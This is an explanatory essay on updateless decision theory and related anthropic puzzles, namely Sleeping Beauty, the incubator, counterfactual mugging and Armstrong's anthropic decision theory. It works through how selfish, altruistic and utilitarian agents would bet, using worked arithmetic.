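# Updateless decision theory, self-modification and selfish preferences

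## What are copying problems, and what makes a preference selfish?

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice in which an agent chooses a policy before observing anything and then follows it whatever it observes. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. People who work on the theory often test it on odd cases in which one person becomes two, or in which somebody forgets a day and then lives through an identical one.

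Copying problems are awkward for a selfish agent because one person with one set of interests becomes two people, each of whom means somebody different by "me". This raises the question of whether a selfish agent, once copied, has any reason to follow the policy its earlier self would have picked. It also raises the question of whether the agent would want, before being copied, to turn itself into the kind of agent that follows that policy. The answers depend on ordinary decision theory, a long-running dispute about probability, and what "selfish" means once an agent can be copied.

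### Bets, causes and evidence

The usual account of choice under uncertainty is expected utility. Utility is a number for how good the agent considers an outcome, and an act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a ticket costs 40p and pays £1 if a fair coin lands tails, and every penny is worth the same to you. Half the time you end up 60p ahead and half the time 40p behind, so buying is worth ½ × 60 − ½ × 40 = 10p on average, and you should buy. The average drops to zero at 50p, the break-even price, which is the most you should be willing to pay.

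An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act whose causal effects are best, given what she believes now. An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news about the outcome, given those same beliefs. Suppose an exact duplicate of you is in another room, deciding whether to buy the same ticket. A CDT agent in your place ignores the duplicate's choice, because nothing you do has an effect in the other room. An EDT agent takes it into account, because your buying a ticket is excellent evidence that the duplicate is buying one too.

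### Sleeping Beauty and the incubator

Adam Elga brought the Sleeping Beauty problem to wide attention in philosophy in 2000. On Sunday, researchers explain the plan to Beauty and put her to sleep. They wake her on Monday whichever way a fair coin lands, then put her back to sleep. If the coin lands heads, the experiment ends there. If it lands tails, they give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. Nobody tells her what day it is, and the two wakings feel exactly alike. The problem is how confident she should be, on waking, that the coin landed heads.

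Nick Bostrom's incubator does the same thing with people in place of days. In his original version, from the chapter *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a machine in an otherwise empty world tosses a fair coin. On tails it creates one man, who has a black beard. On heads it creates two men in separate dark rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, drops the beards and swaps the coin's outcomes, so that heads creates one person and tails creates two, in identical rooms. This makes the case match Sleeping Beauty, except for the important difference that the people in the incubator have no earlier self who could have made plans for them, as Beauty does on Sunday.

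In both cases a person can know everything about how the world went and still not know their own place in it. Suppose Beauty wakes and learns that the coin landed tails. She now knows the whole history of the experiment, including both wakings, but not whether today is Monday or Tuesday. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) compares this to having a complete map and not knowing where to put the "you are here" arrow.

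An example in that entry, from the philosopher John Perry, shows why the arrow matters for action. Two hikers both know that a bear is attacking the first of them. The first curls up into a ball and the second runs for help. They agree on every fact about the world, but only the first believes "the bear is attacking *me*". *A Stranger Priority?* (Carlsmith 2022) distinguishes an "objective world", which is a complete description of what exists and happens, from a "centered world", which is an objective world together with a particular person and time inside it. When Beauty knows that the coin landed tails but not which day it is, she doesn't know the centre.

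### Two ways to set the odds

Two rules dominate the argument over what Beauty should believe. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), she reasons as if she were randomly drawn from the observers who actually exist in her reference class, the set of observers she counts herself among. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), she weights her credence (degree of belief) in each world by the number of observers in her situation that it contains.

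In Carlsmith's formulation, SIA and SSA reasoners both start from a prior of 1/2 on heads and 1/2 on tails, but they update it differently. An SIA reasoner multiplies each world's prior by the number of observers in it who have her evidence, which is one for heads and two for tails. The odds of heads to tails become 1 to 2, so heads gets 1/3. An SSA reasoner multiplies instead by the *fraction* of her reference class who have her evidence. If the reference class is just the wakings in the experiment, that fraction is 1 in both worlds, so heads stays at 1/2. She then splits the 1/2 on tails evenly between Monday and Tuesday.

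| Beauty's credence on waking | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, and it is Monday | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tails, and it is Monday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails, and it is Tuesday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Heads, after she learns that it is Monday | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The same arithmetic covers the incubator, with rooms for days. Philosophers call people who answer 1/2 halfers and people who answer 1/3 thirders.

Each rule has a consequence that is hard to accept. SSA's is in the last row of the table. The researchers could toss the coin on Monday night, since they need the result only for Tuesday. An SSA reasoner who learns that it is Monday would then be two-thirds confident that a fair coin, not yet tossed, will land heads. SIA's problem appears with larger numbers. Carlsmith imagines waking in a white room and reading that God tossed a fair coin and created one person if it landed heads, or a million if it landed tails.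 An SIA reasoner gives heads about one chance in a million, with no evidence except the message on the wall. Carlsmith still thinks SIA is the better theory, and that we should consider accepting this result.

The dispute is still open. In *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, Schwarz (2025) asks which way of revising her Sunday beliefs would make Beauty's beliefs most accurate on average, and concludes that she should wake on Monday with credence 1/2 in heads. He also grants that her evidence that morning supports 1/3. In his view, the first answer meets a standard for how someone liable to lose information should change their beliefs, while the second meets a standard for how well a belief fits the evidence at hand. He suggests that the conflict between these standards may explain part of the long disagreement.

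Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, replies to Schwarz and attacks David Lewis's older defence of 1/2. Lewis argued that Beauty learns nothing relevant by waking up, since she knew all along that she would. Ackermans supposes that Beauty has a lucid dream early on both Monday and Tuesday, whatever the coin does. In the dream she has learned nothing about the coin, so her credence in heads is 1/2, but part of that must go to the possibility that it is Tuesday and the coin landed heads. When the researchers then wake her, she can rule that possibility out, and her credence in heads drops below 1/2. If the two days are also equally likely in the dream and independent of the coin, each of the four combinations of day and coin result starts at 1/4. Ruling out heads on Tuesday leaves three equally likely possibilities, one of which is heads, so her credence in heads becomes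 1/3.

This argument seems hard to resist if one accepts that dreaming Beauty has rational credences, but a halfer would presumably reject that premise. Ackermans reports that most published positions are thirder. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) nevertheless defends 1/2 again, partly on the ground that taking Bayes' theorem at face value seems to commit a thirder to saying that Beauty might not wake at all on heads.

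Armstrong points out that choosing between SSA and SIA doesn't determine what Beauty should do, because she also has to decide whether to take account of her copies' choices, which is the issue between CDT and EDT. She also has to know whether she cares what happens to her copies.

### Whose welfare counts

Preferences, like beliefs, can refer to "me". An indexical preference is one that nobody can state without a word such as "I", "here" or "now". Armstrong's example is a pair of nationalists from different countries who both believe in "my country, right or wrong". They express the same view in the same words but would fight on opposite sides. Two perfect copies can therefore want incompatible things even if they differ only in location.

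Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory I*, a forum post that introduces the longer paper, gives the main terms rather special meanings:

- A *selfish* agent has preferences only about its own welfare. Its motto is "Give me that chocolate bar."
- A *selfless* agent cares about some state of the world and not about anyone's welfare, its own included. Somebody who wants only to save the rainforests is selfless, and so, arguably, is a patriot. Selfless agents needn't be nice. In the longer paper Armstrong calls them "non-indexical".
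- A *total utilitarian* adds up everybody's welfare, so one more happy child makes the world better.
- An *average utilitarian* divides that sum by the number of people, much as a politician might aim to raise income per head.

The longer paper adds to these the *copy-altruistic* agent, who is selfish towards strangers and generous towards copies. She would rather have the chocolate bar than let Cinderella have it, but she doesn't mind whether she or the other Sleeping Beauty eats it. Copy-altruists can also be total or average, depending on how they combine the copies' welfare.

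Armstrong mentions in passing a trade that separates most of these agents. Suppose the coin has landed tails, and the Monday Beauty can give up one chocolate so that the Tuesday Beauty gets three. If each chocolate is one unit of welfare and only the two Beauties count, the trade raises total welfare from 1 to 3 and average welfare from 1/2 to 3/2. Both kinds of utilitarian favour the trade, and so does the copy-altruist. The rainforest-saver is indifferent. A selfish Monday Beauty opposes the trade and a selfish Tuesday Beauty favours it, even though they agree on all the facts about the coin and the chocolate.

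The total and the average can rank outcomes differently only when the number of people varies, as it does in the incubator. If everyone the machine creates gets one chocolate, the tails world has twice the total of the heads world but the same average.

Selfishness is the hardest of these to define. Armstrong notes that even a selfish agent has to care about some future version of herself, or she could hardly make decisions at all. The difficulty is deciding how far that care extends. He imagines two people, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, who are identical except for their labels. If the coin lands heads, only one of them exists, and it might be either. A "physically" selfish Sleeping Beauty cares only about Sleeping Beauty, so she places no value on a heads world that contains only Snow White. A "psychologically" selfish Sleeping Beauty values whoever exists in the heads world, since that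 person would have the same mind. When both people exist, neither kind of selfish agent cares about the other copy.

### When an earlier self and a later self disagree

A person's earlier and later preferences can conflict even without copying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes someone who sincerely plans to save for retirement but, each time she has a chance to save, prefers to spend the money on one last indulgence. This is dynamic inconsistency, in which the earlier self wants the later self to do one thing, but the later self prefers to do another when the time comes.

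A simple calculation reproduces the pattern. Suppose somebody values a future sum by dividing it by one plus the number of years she has to wait. Offered £100 in five years or £150 in six, she values the first at about £17 and the second at about £21, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. Five years later, she can have the £100 immediately and values it at £100, while the £150 is still a year away and she values it at £75. She takes the £100, even though she has learned nothing new. Somebody who discounted money by the same percentage for every year of waiting would never switch. Cheung (2024) calls this property "time consistency", meaning that preferences do not change merely because time passes.

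People who expect a reversal can try to commit themselves in advance. Armstrong lists some ways, including putting money in escrow, making a public promise, and self-modification, in which an agent with access to its own decision procedure rewrites it. He assumes that agents can generally commit their later selves, except when a later self doesn't remember the commitment or has different preferences. He says the second exception covers identical selfish copies, even when they are the same agent at different moments.

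On Sunday, a selfish Beauty has two wakings ahead of her, on Monday and Tuesday, and at both she will remember being the Sunday Beauty. She may well care about her two successors equally, in which case she wants the Monday Beauty to give up one chocolate so that the Tuesday Beauty gets three. But when she is told on Monday what day it is, she keeps the chocolate if she cares only about herself and doesn't count someone who will never remember this morning as herself. Unlike the saver, she hasn't grown impatient, and she knew on Sunday that Monday would come. She would still describe her preference as "what is best for me", but "me" now includes only one of the two successors it included on Sunday.

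## What does updateless decision theory tell an agent to do?

The Sunday Beauty and the Monday Beauty disagree about the chocolates because "me" includes different people for each of them. An agent can also disagree with its earlier self just because it has learned something, even if nobody has copied it and it cares about the same things as before. The best-known case comes from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on LessWrong, the forum where much of the work on UDT appeared.

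### A coin that has already landed

Omega is a stock character in these puzzles, a being that never lies and can predict what you would do. It tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. You had never heard of this game before the toss, and you will never meet Omega again. Nesov also stipulates that the coin lands the same way in practically every quantum world, so you can't count on a parallel version of you collecting the prize.

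Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 on average, because you gain $10,000 half the time and lose $100 the other half. Being someone who refuses is worth nothing, since no money changes hands however the coin lands.

After the toss, an agent that updates on tails gives heads a probability of zero, so paying looks like a certain loss of $100 with nothing in return. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, CDT and EDT agents both refuse. The CDT agent refuses because paying can't cause anything to happen in a world where the coin landed heads. Paying would give the EDT agent excellent news about what Omega would have done on heads, but that news is worthless to her because she already knows the coin landed tails.

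A UDT agent pays. Nesov grants that this seems absurd once the coin has landed. A reply to his post tries to make it seem less absurd by imagining that the coin had landed heads. Omega tells you that it would have given you $10,000, but it worked out that you would have refused to pay on tails. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays, and being that sort of person means paying when the coin lands tails. I think most people would share that wish, but it is less clear that it gives someone who has already seen tails a reason to pay.

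An ordinary agent who heard about the game in advance could commit to paying. Nesov suggests a contract with a third party under which you lose $1,000 if you refuse Omega. After tails, you would then pay the $100 under any decision theory, because refusing would lose you more. In his version of the game, you hear about it too late to sign a contract, so only the way you reason can make you pay.

### Choosing from the prior

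A UDT agent gets to its answer as follows:

1. It lists the ways the world might go, including any that its observations have since ruled out.
2. It gives each of these worlds its prior probability, which is the probability the agent started from before observing anything.
3. For every policy it could follow, it works out what would happen in each world if it followed that policy.
4. It multiplies the utility of each result by the prior probability of that world, adds up the products for each policy, and picks the policy with the highest total.
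5. Only then does it look at what it has actually observed, find the action that the chosen policy assigns to that observation, and do it.

Benya (2014), in *SUDT*, stripped the theory down to this much so that people could work through puzzles about copies without the heavier machinery of the full version. The name stands for "simple updateless decision theory". In symbols, the agent chooses the policy π that makes the following sum as large as possible:

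EU(π) = Σ P(w) × U(o(w, π))

Here *w* is a possible world, such as the one where the coin lands heads, and P(w) is its prior probability. The outcome o(w, π) is everything the agent cares about that happens if *w* is the real world and the agent follows π. U gives the utility of that outcome, without marking anybody in the world as "me". Σ adds up the results for all the possible worlds, and EU(π) is the expected utility of the policy.

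Counterfactual mugging has two possible worlds and only one observation that calls for a decision, which is Omega asking for money. The agent therefore has two policies to compare, paying and refusing. If every dollar is worth the same to you, you can compare them by the expected number of dollars each one yields.

| Policy | Heads (prior 1/2) | Tails (prior 1/2) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
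| Pay if Omega asks | +$10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse if Omega asks | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An updating agent fills in the same table but changes the weights to 0 and 1 when it sees tails, so the sums become −$100 and $0. In *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), the forum writer AlephNeil argues that UDT consists only of maximising *unconditional* expected utility, whereas an ordinary agent first conditions on what it has seen.

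A UDT agent still takes evidence into account. Wei Dai, who invented the theory, gives an example in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Somebody draws balls one at a time, without replacement, from an urn containing five red and five white. Before each draw, the agent has to state a probability that the next ball will be red. It earns a logarithmic score, which is higher the more probability the agent gave to the colour that was drawn.

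A policy for this game needs an entry for every sequence of colours the agent might have seen so far. The entry for "red, red" affects the agent's score only in the worlds where the first two balls are red, and in those worlds three of the remaining eight balls are red. The entry that gives the best average score is therefore 3/8, which is also what an ordinary reasoner would say after seeing two red balls. The UDT agent reaches this answer without ruling out the worlds that begin with a white ball, because those worlds make no difference to which entry is best.

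UDT and ordinary updating lead to different actions only when what the agent does after one observation matters in worlds where it never makes that observation, or when the agent faces the same observation more than once. AlephNeil argues that an agent that never forgets anything and faces only chance events can find the best policy by working backwards from the end of the game, updating as it goes. This method fails if the agent is forgetful, as Sleeping Beauty is, because it can then be in the same state of information twice. It also fails if the world contains what AlephNeil calls "telepathic robots", machines such as Omega that respond to the agent's policy before the agent has carried it out.

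Benya uses a case with copies to show how little the descriptions of the two kinds of problem differ. Omega makes a million copies of you and tosses a coin with a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads. On heads, it puts every copy in a green room. On tails, it puts one copy in a green room and the rest in red rooms. It then asks whoever is in a green room to say heads or tails. If the answer matches the coin, something wonderful happens to the world; otherwise Omega destroys it.

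Suppose you wake up in a green room. If you update on the colour, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 that the coin landed heads, because nearly all the copies in green rooms are in the heads world, and this outweighs the coin's bias. SIA gives this result, and so does SSA if all million copies are in your reference class. Since the other copies will reason as you do, you might conclude that you should all say "heads". But a policy of saying "heads" in green rooms saves the world only when the coin lands heads, which happens one time in a thousand. A policy of saying "tails" saves it the other 999 times, so a UDT agent follows that policy.

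The sum does not include the number of copies in green rooms. There are two worlds and one observation that calls for a decision, just as there were when Omega wanted $100. In Benya's view, the odds of 1,000 to 1 may be good ones to *believe* if you are curious about how the coin landed, but they give the wrong answer when you use them to make the decision.

### Dai's oracle and the first version of the theory

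Dai was writing about how people would handle probabilities once minds could be copied in 1997, long before he had a decision theory and when he had no interest in AI. His *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (2012) starts with Sleeping Beauty, then turns to uncertainty about one's own place in the world more generally. It also includes quantum suicide, the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the problem of how to decide anything if all possible worlds exist. Under the post, he tells a sceptical reader that his interest in these questions is mostly philosophical.

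The idea behind UDT appears in *no need for anthropic reasoning*, a message Dai sent to a mailing list (Dai 2001). He thought choosing a reference class was a serious problem for reasoning about one's place in the world, and suggested doing without one. He imagined an oracle, a machine that isn't conscious and answers questions to achieve some goal, such as maximising social welfare. Most proposals would leave such a machine out of the reference class. But it could simulate all the possible worlds and find every significant instance of itself that was about to answer the same question, without having to determine which instance it was.

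A year later, he retracted the claim in Dai (2002) that SSA was incorrect, saying that he had forgotten to apply game theory. In his example, two copies of one person choose prizes for that person. One copy chooses between a good television and a worse one, and the other chooses between a stereo and a television. The second copy's best choice may well depend on what the first one does, even though they want exactly the same things.

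Rice's *Timeline of decision theory* lists another forerunner from 2006 and dates the first full statement of the theory to August 2009, five months after Nesov's post. That statement, Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory*, doesn't yet use the name "updateless". Dai wrote it to try to combine the ideas that people were discussing on the forum, partly because he had given up hope that Eliezer Yudkowsky would soon publish his own timeless decision theory.

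Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. You are a program, S. You receive an input, X, which contains all your memories and everything you currently sense, and you return an output, Y. The physical world is a larger program that runs S somewhere inside it. If you return Y, then every part of the world that runs S on X also gets Y, as does every part that runs a different program that always gives the same output as S. These linked decisions must come out the same because the same reasoning produces them. Omega's prediction depends on S in much the same way, which is how your choice on tails can matter to what Omega does on heads.

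McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out the calculation in a form that is easier to check than the original. On receiving X, the agent gives each possible output Y the score

EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

and returns the output with the highest score. E is a complete list of histories, one for each of the world programs that the agent cares about. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that these programs would run in exactly that way if the agent returned Y on input X. For any given X and Y, these probabilities add up to one. Dai calls M the agent's "mathematical intuition". U(E) is the utility of the whole list, and Σ adds up over all the possible lists.

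This formula has no separate term for the prior because U already includes it. If the agent cares about each world program independently of the others, U(E) is the sum of the utilities of the separate histories, each multiplied by the prior probability of its program. In counterfactual mugging, for example, U is half of what the agent has at the end of the heads program plus half of what it has at the end of the tails program.

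Dai works through that case with the sides of the coin swapped and an agent that starts with $100. If Omega predicts perfectly, a policy of paying leaves the agent with nothing on one side of the coin and $10,100 on the other, for an average of $5,050. Refusing leaves it with $100 either way, so paying is again better by $4,950 on average. Paying can still be better if Omega predicts imperfectly. It costs $50 on average, because the agent pays $100 half the time. Each percentage point that paying adds to the chance that Omega predicts payment is worth $50 on average, so paying is better if it adds more than one point.

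### Two numbered copies

The formula that McAllister took from Dai's 2009 post scores outputs for the input the agent has just received, rather than policies. Dai had assumed that an agent that chose the best output for each input would end up following the best policy, but in February 2010 he found a case where it would not.

Omega tells you that it has just copied you and given each copy a number, 1 or 2. Yours is 1. Each of you has to choose A or B without talking to the other. If you choose differently, you each get $10; otherwise you get nothing.

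An agent running the 2009 algorithm, which Dai now calls UDT1, has to work out what its choosing A would imply about the copy with the other number. Suppose it concludes that the other copy would also choose A. By symmetry, if the agent chose B, the other copy would choose B too, so the agent expects to win nothing either way. Suppose instead it concludes that the other copy would choose the opposite of whatever it chose. Then A and B both appear to be worth $10, and the agent might as well choose A. But the other copy reasons the same way and also chooses A, so they both win nothing.

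Dai's solution, UDT1.1, is to put the input aside at first and compare whole policies. With two inputs and two outputs, there are four.

| Action on seeing 1 | Action on seeing 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two policies tie for best, so the agent needs a rule for choosing between them. Because both copies run the same program, they apply the same rule and choose the same policy, for instance the one in the third row. Each copy then looks up its own number in that policy, and copy 1 finds A while copy 2 finds B.

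McAllister gives the new formula too:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

Here *f* is a policy, and M(f, E) is the probability that the world programs would run as E describes if the agent followed *f*. The other symbols mean the same as before. The formula no longer contains X, so the agent can do the whole calculation before it receives any input. McAllister notes that if the agent remembers the result, it can look up what to do and never has to calculate an expected utility again. In this report, "UDT" without a number means this version.

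Some readers doubted that the theory needed the change. One pointed out that UDT1 could win the $10 if its mathematical intuition led each copy to treat the other's choice as already settled, so that copy 1 expected copy 2 to choose B and copy 2 expected copy 1 to choose A. Another called this cheating, and I think that's fair, because whoever built that intuition into the agent would have had to pick the policy first.

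UDT1 can also go wrong without ties. Suppose somebody tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and asks whether it wants $10 or $20. The agent gets nothing if it would have given a different answer on seeing the other side. A UDT1 agent that for some reason expects itself to say "$10" on heads does best to say "$10" on tails, and vice versa, so the expectation comes true. A UDT1.1 agent compares the four possible policies and says "$20" on both sides.

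### What the formula leaves open

Anyone using the formula has to supply the prior, and the result can depend heavily on it. A reply to Nesov's post introduces No-mega, who is as trustworthy as Omega but gives $10,000 to anyone who *would have refused* to pay Omega. Suppose your prior probability is *p* for meeting No-mega and 1 − *p* for meeting Omega. A policy of paying Omega is then worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth *p* × $10,000, so paying is better if *p* is less than about 33%.

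If you started at 40%, UDT tells you to refuse Omega, even when Omega is standing in front of you and No-mega plainly isn't. An agent that updates can recover from a bad prior as evidence comes in. A UDT agent can also respond to evidence, as it does with the urn, but in cases like this one it still acts on the odds it started with. One reader of Nesov's post asked why anybody would use an old prior when they have a current posterior. The formula can't justify this, and it doesn't specify how much the agent may already know when it sets its prior. If the prior already includes the fact that the coin landed tails, even a UDT agent keeps its $100.

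Working out what follows from a policy is harder still. What a program returns on a given input is a mathematical fact, like the millionth digit of pi. So when an agent compares returning A with returning B, at least one of the two is mathematically impossible, though the agent doesn't yet know which. It needs sensible probabilities for what would follow in either case. Dai assumes that the mathematical intuition can provide them, but says that how to handle this kind of uncertainty is an open problem, as is how to translate an agent's preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

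The choice of method here can change the answer. Suppose that a lesion causes cancer and also makes people choose to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. AlephNeil says that a policy of smoking doesn't make it more likely that you have the lesion. On his reading of UDT, we imagine the agent writing its decision procedure from scratch, which removes any influence the lesion had on it, so the agent should smoke if it enjoys smoking. A reader who otherwise admired his summary thought this reframing was cheating.

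More computing power can also make a UDT agent do worse. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box if it expects you to take only that box, and leaves it empty if it expects you to also take a second box containing $1,000. A UDT agent normally takes one box and gets the million. But Rice's timeline records that in April 2010 Gary Drescher proposed a version in which the agent can simulate the predictor. If the agent has enough computing power, it can work out what the predictor must have concluded, treat that as a settled fact, and then take both boxes, since this gets it an extra $1,000 either way. The predictor can foresee this, so it leaves the closed box empty. Although UDT1.1 ignores the agent's observations when it chooses a policy, it still uses the results of the agent's calculations, so here the agent gets $1,000 instead of $1 million.

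Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in 2017, is closely related to UDT. Both evaluate a choice by what follows if the agent's decision procedure gives a certain output wherever it runs. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, traces FDT to the conviction that we should judge whether behaviour is rational by how well it turns out for the agent. On this view, people who take one box in Newcomb's problem are rational because they end up richer.

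UDT1.1 also relies on the copies having the same program and the same preferences. This ensures that the two numbered copies settle on the same policy when each runs through the four options. If their programs differed, they might break the tie differently, and if their preferences differed, they might not agree on which policies were tied. Dai had hoped that agents with different preferences could reach a fair result just by taking account of how their decisions are linked. After considering the numbered copies, he suspected that this might be impossible, since links between decisions hadn't been enough even for two copies of one agent who both wanted the same $10.

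## What does it recommend when all the copies want the same thing?

The two numbered copies could settle on one policy because they ran the same program and both wanted the same $10. The people in the incubator are in a similar position if they are exact copies and none of them favors herself over the others. Suppose the machine creates one person on heads and two on tails, then offers everyone it has created a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. The problem is to find the ticket's break-even price.

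### One ticket, two prices

Armstrong finds that the answer depends on how the buyers combine different people's welfare. Nobody can tell how the coin landed or which room she is in, so everybody has the same observation, and a policy is just a decision to buy or refuse at a given price. If the price is *x* pounds, a policy of buying leaves one person *x* worse off on heads. On tails, it leaves two people better off by 1 − *x* each. A total utilitarian adds the two gains together, so for her the policy is worth

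½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2

This is zero when *x* is 2/3, so she should buy at any price below about 67p. An average utilitarian divides the gains on tails by the two people who share them. For her the policy is worth

½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − x

and she should pay no more than 50p. At a price of 60p, one of them buys and the other refuses.

| Value of buying at 60p | Heads (prior 1/2) | Tails (prior 1/2) | Expected utility |
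|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarian | −60p | +80p | +10p |
| Average utilitarian | −60p | +40p | −10p |

In both rows, the utilitarian gives tails a probability of 1/2. The total utilitarian pays more than the average utilitarian because two people win on tails and she counts them both.

Their purchases still look like those of a thirder and a halfer. A thirder who bets only on her own account gives tails a probability of 2/3 and will pay up to 67p, while a halfer will pay up to 50p. Armstrong therefore calls the total utilitarian's behaviour "SIA-like" and the average utilitarian's "SSA-like". An observer couldn't tell from the purchase alone whether someone who paid 60p thought tails was likely or cared about two winners.

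Other unselfish agents also pay up to 67p. The rainforest-saver does because two winning tickets protect twice as much forest as one, and so does a copy-altruist who adds up her copies' welfare. Armstrong assumes that the seller is an unconscious machine and that the money appears from nowhere or vanishes, since a thorough altruist would otherwise worry about the seller's losses.

The average utilitarian's price is less stable, because it depends on how many other people's welfare she includes in the average. If there are *n* of them, buying raises the average by 2(1 − x)/(2 + n) on tails and lowers it by x/(1 + n) on heads, and the two balance when *x* is 2(1 + n)/(4 + 3n). With no outsiders this is 50p, with one it is about 57p, and with ten it is about 65p. As *n* grows, the price approaches 67p, because the extra copy on tails hardly changes the number she divides by. Armstrong compares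 this to a familiar complaint about SSA, that enlarging the reference class changes the probabilities. Here the people she cares about take the place of the reference class.

### Prices from principles

UDT gives these prices directly, because the sums above apply its formula to two worlds. Armstrong wanted to derive them from principles that people might accept regardless of their views on UDT, SSA or SIA.

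He starts with the principle that an agent can commit its later selves to a choice. On Sunday, an unselfish Beauty can work out that her later selves will buy one ticket if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. If she is a total utilitarian, she wants them to pay up to 67p a ticket, so she commits them to it.

Armstrong's forum post *Anthropic Decision Theory III* uses a slightly different principle. If an earlier and a later self have the same knowledge and preferences, the earlier self will never give up anything of value to change the later self's decision. A reader objected that Beauty no longer has the same knowledge once she is awake in the experiment. One suggested fix was to apply the principle to her "conditional decision", which amounts to a policy in UDT's sense.

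The incubator problem has no Sunday, so nobody can make a commitment for the people in it. Armstrong assumes that how a problem came about doesn't matter. If two problems have identical agents, choices, probabilities and consequences, the agents should decide the same way in both. To support this, he imagines giving Beauty an extra drug that makes her forget everything before Monday, then offering to sell her back the memories while she decides about the ticket. It seems she shouldn't pay, since the memories wouldn't help her decide. The people in the incubator should therefore act as if they had once been a single person who planned for them all.

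The forum post proposes instead that identical agents with the same knowledge and preferences should decide as if one agent controlled all their actions. Armstrong admits that some people will find it too strong to assume that adding or removing a copy makes no difference. A committed CDT agent would also object, because treating several people's actions as one choice is very close to what she denies. These principles make the 67p price more natural, but they probably won't persuade anyone who rejects linked decisions altogether. Armstrong needs his third principle, about linked decisions, only for selfish agents.

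### Linking people who aren't identical

Exact copies know that they will decide alike. Armstrong's anthropic decision theory (ADT) extends this idea to agents who are not identical. He describes ADT as the version of updateless decision theory (UDT) for problems about one's own place in the world.

He defines a *linking* as a restriction on the combinations of decisions two agents could make, such as "we will both do the same thing". A linking is *self-confirming* if believing it leads the agents to decisions that make it true. An ADT agent looks for self-confirming linkings and accepts one with any agent who would do the same. It then assumes the linking holds and maximises expected utility using the ordinary prior probabilities of the worlds.

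In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If two identical players both believe that they will make the same choice, they compare mutual loyalty with mutual betrayal and choose loyalty, so their belief is true. If they both believe that they will make opposite choices, each prefers to be the betrayer, so they both betray and their belief is false.

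Armstrong returns to the ticket for an example with agents who differ, supposing that the buyers are selfless, like the rainforest-saver. Each has an independent 50% chance of liking the ticket's colour enough to value it at an extra 5p. At any price below 67p, they can still safely believe that they will make the same decision, because both will buy. At 68p the belief isn't self-confirming, because if both held it, a buyer who liked the colour would buy and one who didn't would refuse. If neither holds it, both refuse, and so they make the same decision anyway.

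Agents may have several self-confirming linkings available. Armstrong notes that CDT amounts to accepting one of them, in which everybody acts as if their decisions were independent. Other linkings are often better for everyone, but agents may prefer different ones and then have to bargain. ADT has no method for bargaining. Armstrong assumes that the agents have one agreed way to divide the gains, and he doesn't claim that ADT is the ideal decision theory. Identical agents with the same unselfish goals have nothing to bargain over, so the 67p and 50p prices don't depend on this assumption.

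### Ten people and a charity

Linked decisions also cause trouble for people who update, even when nobody has been copied or has forgotten anything. The forum member Psy-Kosh invented an example, which another member, cousin_it, simplified in *Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem*. Ten people want to help children in Africa. They go into separate rooms, and an organiser tosses a fair coin. On heads, the organiser makes one of them, chosen at random, a "decider", and on tails, nine of them. Each person learns only whether she herself is a decider. Each decider then says "yea" or "nay", and the organiser makes a donation that depends on the answers and the coin.

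| What the deciders say | Heads (one decider) | Tails (nine deciders) | Expected donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All say "yea" | $100 | $1,000 | $550 |
| All say "nay" | $700 | $700 | $700 |

If the deciders disagree, the charity gets nothing. Before the toss, the ten people should plainly agree to say "nay".

Suppose you are in your room and learn that you are a decider. You had a 90% chance of becoming one on tails and a 10% chance on heads, so you should now be 90% confident that the coin landed tails. If the other deciders reason as you do, saying "yea" seems to be worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910. That beats $700, so you say "yea", and so does every other decider. They have all abandoned the better policy, even though each still wants exactly what she wanted before the toss.

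The 90% is correct, although some readers of the post thought it must be wrong. If the organiser ran the game many times, nine out of ten people who learned they were deciders would be in a game where the coin had landed tails. The $910 is also correct as the average donation a decider would see if all deciders said "yea", but it is a bad guide to which policy raises more money.

To see why, imagine that every decider writes the donation down in a notebook. If they say "yea", a tails game puts $1,000 in nine notebooks and a heads game puts $100 in one. The ten notebooks together gain an average of ½ × $9,000 + ½ × $100 = $4,550 per game. If they say "nay", they gain ½ × $6,300 + ½ × $700 = $3,500. These totals are in the same ratio as $910 and $700. "Yea" has the higher total only because the notebooks record each tails donation nine times, though the charity receives it once.

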